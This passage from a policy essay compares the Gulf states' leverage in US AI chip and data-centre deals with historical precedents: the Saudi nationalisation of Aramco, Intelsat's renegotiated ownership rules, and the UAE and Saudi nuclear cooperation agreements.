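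Two Saudis joined Aramco's board in 1959. In 1968 the oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, sought half of the company for the state, according to Arab News. An agreement of late 1972 gave the state 25 per cent from January 1973, which was to rise in steps to 51 per cent in the early 1980s. The state moved faster than planned, holding 60 per cent in 1974 and 100 per cent in 1980, according to a timeline in the company's magazine, AramcoWorld (2008). The last purchase was financially retroactive to 1976, according to Saudi Aramco's *1980s*.

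After they sold, the Americans went on providing services for a fee and buying much of the oil. Aramco got its first Saudi president in 1984, and the government took full control only in November 1988, according to *Energy to the World* (McMurray, 2024), a history that the company itself published.

### Why the American owners gave way

Having oil in the ground was not enough to give a country control of it. Iran nationalised its British-run industry in 1951, but the big oil companies boycotted Iranian oil and replaced it with more from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Iran's income collapsed, and in 1953 the United States and Britain helped overthrow the prime minister who had ordered the nationalisation.

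Twenty years later nobody had enough spare oil to do this to Saudi Arabia. McMurray reports that in 1972 experts put the margin between world supply and demand at about half a million barrels a day, whereas Aramco alone had produced 4.5 million a day the year before. The Saudi share of world oil exports rose from 13 per cent in 1970 to 21 per cent in 1973. According to GAO's *Issues Related to Foreign Sources of Oil for the United States*, the country was importing 35 per cent of its petroleum before the Arab embargo of October 1973. MEED's *Saudi Aramco* describes that month as when power shifted from the large oil companies to the producing states.

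In January 1974, American companies still owned three-quarters of Aramco, but the Saudi government could already give it orders. The company needed the king's permission to fuel American warships. Yamani told American diplomats that month that he had allowed it to resume supplying the US Navy's Sixth and Seventh Fleets, on condition that no books in Saudi Arabia recorded the deliveries (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State*, 1974).

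US officials accepted the purchase of shares as an alternative to hostile nationalisation and intervened only to secure adequate compensation, according to a review by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. The officials cared more about a steady supply of oil than about who owned the wells.

Saudi Arabia also had people who knew the work. In 1971, Saudis made up 82 per cent of Aramco's 10,107 employees, though Americans held most of the senior posts. Enrolment in the company's industrial training centres rose from 1,000 in 1970 to 5,500 in 1975. Frank Jungers, Aramco's chief executive from 1973 to 1978, called training Saudis his main accomplishment. McMurray writes that Jungers sometimes acted against the wishes of the company's American shareholders, and that the resulting tension contributed to his early resignation.

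The economist Raymond Vernon called what happened in industries like this the "obsolescing bargain." A foreign company can demand generous terms before it invests because it can still go elsewhere. Once it has built wells and pipelines, it can't move them, so the host country can ask for more.

In Abu Dhabi the bargain works mostly in the other direction, because G42, not OpenAI, is sinking its money into the site. There is also much less time to renegotiate over chips than there was over oil. Saudi Arabia got its first shares forty years after the 1933 concession, and a data centre would replace its chips about eight times in that period.

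The Gulf also supplies a far smaller share of the world's computing than it did of the world's oil. A finished Stargate UAE would have less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If that total doubled every year, the rest of the world would add the same amount in little more than a week. Losing the site might hurt OpenAI badly, but it would not put an American president under the kind of pressure that queues at petrol stations did.

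The Gulf's bargaining position would be closer to the one Yamani had in the oil negotiations if electricity became the scarce input. If American companies could not find enough power at home or in other friendly countries, and came to depend on the Gulf for, say, a fifth of their computing, the UAE and Saudi Arabia could ask for better terms, much as he did. But they would have to use that advantage while they still had a supply of working chips.

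### Intelsat and its deadline for new terms

The members of Intelsat reduced the American share without a crisis because the original agreement specified when they would renegotiate. Governments signed that agreement in Washington on 20 August 1964. The signatories owned the satellites in proportion to their payments, according to the text published by the British foreign ministry, FCDO (1966). Comsat, a private company that Congress had created to represent the United States, began with about 61 per cent and managed the system.

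Votes on the governing committee followed these shares. An important decision needed the votes of Comsat plus at least 12.5 more, or the same total from others:

- 61 + 12.5 = 73.5 votes needed
- 100 − 61 = 39 votes held by everyone else

Comsat therefore needed a few partners to pass anything, but the partners could pass nothing without Comsat. The agreement protected this position as new members joined. Newcomers could receive at most 17 per cent, taken from all existing members in proportion, so Comsat's share could not fall below a majority:

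- 61 × 0.83 ≈ 50.6 per cent

European governments accepted these terms because they had no comparable satellites, but they insisted that the terms be temporary. Article IX required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, after which a conference would meet. A paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers* shows that the United States submitted its ideas in October 1967. The conference opened in Washington in February 1969, and *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969) lists the committee's report among its documents.

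The members had hoped to have permanent rules in force by 1970, but governments could not sign them until 20 August 1971, according to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1972). The rules took effect on 12 February 1973. The United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* first required approval from two-thirds of the member states, holding at least two-thirds of the shares. Comsat still had more than half of the shares, so the United States could have blocked the rules that reduced its role.

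It had reasons not to. An international telephone call needs equipment at both ends, so an American satellite over the Atlantic was of little use without ground stations in Europe. Washington also wanted a single worldwide network, and a deadlock would have encouraged other countries to build competing networks.

The 1973 rules tied each member's ownership share to its use of the satellites. If a country's share of traffic rose from 2 to 4 per cent, it had to buy another 2 per cent of the system from members whose traffic share had fallen. Members that used more of the system therefore gained votes and took on more of the cost. As telephone traffic grew elsewhere, Comsat's ownership share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s.

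No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the new board, whatever its share. A major decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four members, or the support of all but three members, regardless of their shares. With 40 per cent, the United States could still block a two-thirds majority, but nearly all the other members could overrule it. With a quarter of the votes, it could no longer block a decision alone. Comsat remained the contracted manager until 1979.

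Even as the other members came to own more of the satellites, they still relied mainly on American companies to build them and on NASA to launch them. When France and West Germany asked NASA to launch their Symphonie satellites, the US government agreed only on the condition that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments responded by funding their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. A Gulf state that gained votes in a shared AI project might similarly still need someone else's chips.

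The published terms of the AI deals contain nothing like Article IX. They set no date for a conference on ownership and no formula for expanding Gulf rights. The official summaries may omit parts of the US–UAE agreement, so a confidential review clause is possible, but neither government has mentioned one.

A rule based on use might not help the Gulf much. OpenAI will be the main user of Stargate UAE, so a formula based on each company's use would assign most of the site to the United States. The UAE would do better under a formula based on where the final customers live or who paid for the chips.

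The deeper difference is that Intelsat's members shared ownership of a single system. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each own their models and compete for customers, so a Gulf government has no joint project in which to increase its vote. An American model is also useful to Americans even if nobody in Abu Dhabi can use it. Even Intelsat's shared ownership ended in 2001, when its members turned it into a private company.

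### The Barakah nuclear plant

The UAE has accepted American technology under strict conditions once before, and it did fairly well. American law requires a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before the United States can export reactors or their main parts. The two governments signed one on 21 May 2009, and it took effect on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009).

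In Article 7 the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that reactors use, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Both can also produce material for bombs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) describes this as the first such obligation by an American partner. Negotiators had signed a version without the ban in January 2009, then reopened the text to add it. The UAE Embassy presented the promise as a model for other countries, which could buy fuel abroad under long-term contracts instead of producing it themselves.

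Ten days after the agreement took effect, a consortium led by South Korea's state electricity company, KEPCO, won the contract to build four reactors at Barakah, in the west of Abu Dhabi. The reactor design drew on American technology, so the Koreans needed American approval to export it. Construction began in 2012. Barakah was the first nuclear power plant in the Arab world (Davenport, 2026, *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*). The last reactor entered commercial operation in 2024, and the plant supplies about a quarter of the UAE's electricity.

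The Emirates Nuclear Energy Company, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, owns 82 per cent of the plant and KEPCO owns the other 18. They own Nawah, the company that runs the plant, in the same proportions. In 2012 the Emirati company signed fuel contracts worth about $3 billion with six suppliers from the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Russia, to cover roughly the plant's first 15 years. KEPCO's fuel subsidiary turned the enriched uranium into fuel assemblies for the reactors.

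So the UAE controls the plant but not the technology that makes its fuel. It can accept this because several countries sell the fuel and none can easily stop all the others from selling it. A large reactor uses about 25 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, and an owner worried about a cut-off can store several years' supply without it becoming outdated. Unused GB300s would lose much of their value in that time. Barakah's reactors should run for about 60 years, so the UAE can pay for construction once and spend decades learning to run the plant.

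The nuclear agreement also gives the UAE much firmer rights than it has over chips.

| Question | Nuclear agreement of 2009 | Chip rule of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | 30 years | No fixed term; G42's approval lapses in April 2027 |
| Who can change it? | Both governments together | BIS alone |
| When can Washington end it early? | After a serious violation, with 90 days' written notice | At any time, without advance notice |
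| What if Washington takes equipment back? | It must pay fair market value | No published provision |
| What if a neighbour gets better terms? | The UAE can ask for talks on an amendment | No published provision |

In the nuclear agreement, Washington promised not to seek "any commercial or economic advantage" by withholding its consent to the handling of nuclear material. It appears to have sought such an advantage with chips in 2025, when it granted licences after the Emiratis made plans to invest in the United States. But even in the nuclear agreement, the United States promised only to "endeavor" to ensure a reliable supply of fuel, and American exporters still needed licences for individual shipments.

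Inspectors can define uranium enrichment and measure its product, and a nearly universal treaty supports their work. No comparably clear line separates harmless AI training from dangerous training. The published chip deals don't forbid the UAE to train a frontier model, so in that respect it has accepted a lighter restriction than in its 2009 nuclear agreement, but it has also received weaker guarantees.

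### Saudi Arabia's better nuclear terms

Saudi Arabia refused the conditions that the UAE accepted. Its nuclear talks with Washington lasted more than a decade, mostly because it would not give up enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol, which lets international inspectors visit more places, including undeclared sites. The two governments declared the negotiations complete in November 2025, during the same visit that produced their AI memorandum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026).

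The U.S. Department of Energy announced a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia on 22 July 2026 (*United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*). Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, the energy minister, signed it for the kingdom. He also wrote the 2002 study of how his grandfather played foreign oil companies off against one another.

Under the agreement, the two countries will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes sense. If both then consent in writing, uranium covered by the agreement can be enriched there to 5 per cent, the level most reactors need. After another study they could raise the limit to 20 per cent, which takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade material. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes these terms, adds that the agreement does not require the Additional Protocol. A separate arrangement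 allows extra inspections only at sites of US–Saudi cooperation.

Trump sent the Saudi nuclear agreement to Congress on 24 August. He has said that approval depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition. ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026) reported that the administration was still insisting on the condition. As of 5 December 2026, the agreement was not yet in force. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that it would take effect later that month because Congress had not blocked it, but warned that the new Democratic majorities could still make it difficult to carry out.

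Saudi Arabia had more room to refuse than a chip buyer does. It has sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. That competition doesn't fully explain the concession on enrichment, since the Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has supplied the kingdom with enrichment technology. The Trump administration also wanted reactor sales, but it may not get them. No American company has sold a reactor to India since the US and India made a similar agreement in 2008.

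Refusal also meant that Saudi Arabia still has no power reactor, while the UAE has four. A country can wait 15 years for a better reactor contract and still buy a good reactor. But if Humain had refused chips for even five years while it bargained for firmer rights, it would have missed two or three generations of hardware and probably most of its customers.

If the United States builds an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, press reports suggest that Americans would operate it as a "black box" so that Saudis could not learn the technology. In that respect it may resemble Stargate UAE. The Arms Control Association worries that information could leak, that a war could endanger the plant, or that the Saudi government could seize it after a quarrel. Critics of Stargate UAE have raised the same dangers, though a seized centrifuge would stay useful for much longer than a seized chip.

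The Saudi agreement could improve the UAE's position too. Under the 2009 agreement, American nuclear terms for the UAE must be no less favourable than those for any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If Saudi Arabia gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks about changing its own agreement. Washington has promised only to talk, which need not end the enrichment ban, and the UAE may prefer to keep buying fuel abroad. But the UAE has a written basis for reopening the question because it asked for the clause when it accepted the ban.

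Humain would benefit from a clause like that in the chip deals, since Saudi Arabia still needs licences for chips that listed companies in the UAE can import freely. The UAE could use one if Washington later gave another Gulf state better terms. The UAE could also ask for a fixed term, notice before any cut-off and a date for reviewing its rights. It could make these requests when the decision on G42 is due in April 2027, and offer the sale of G42 shares to Americans in exchange. It will have less to bargain with once a majority of the company has been sold.
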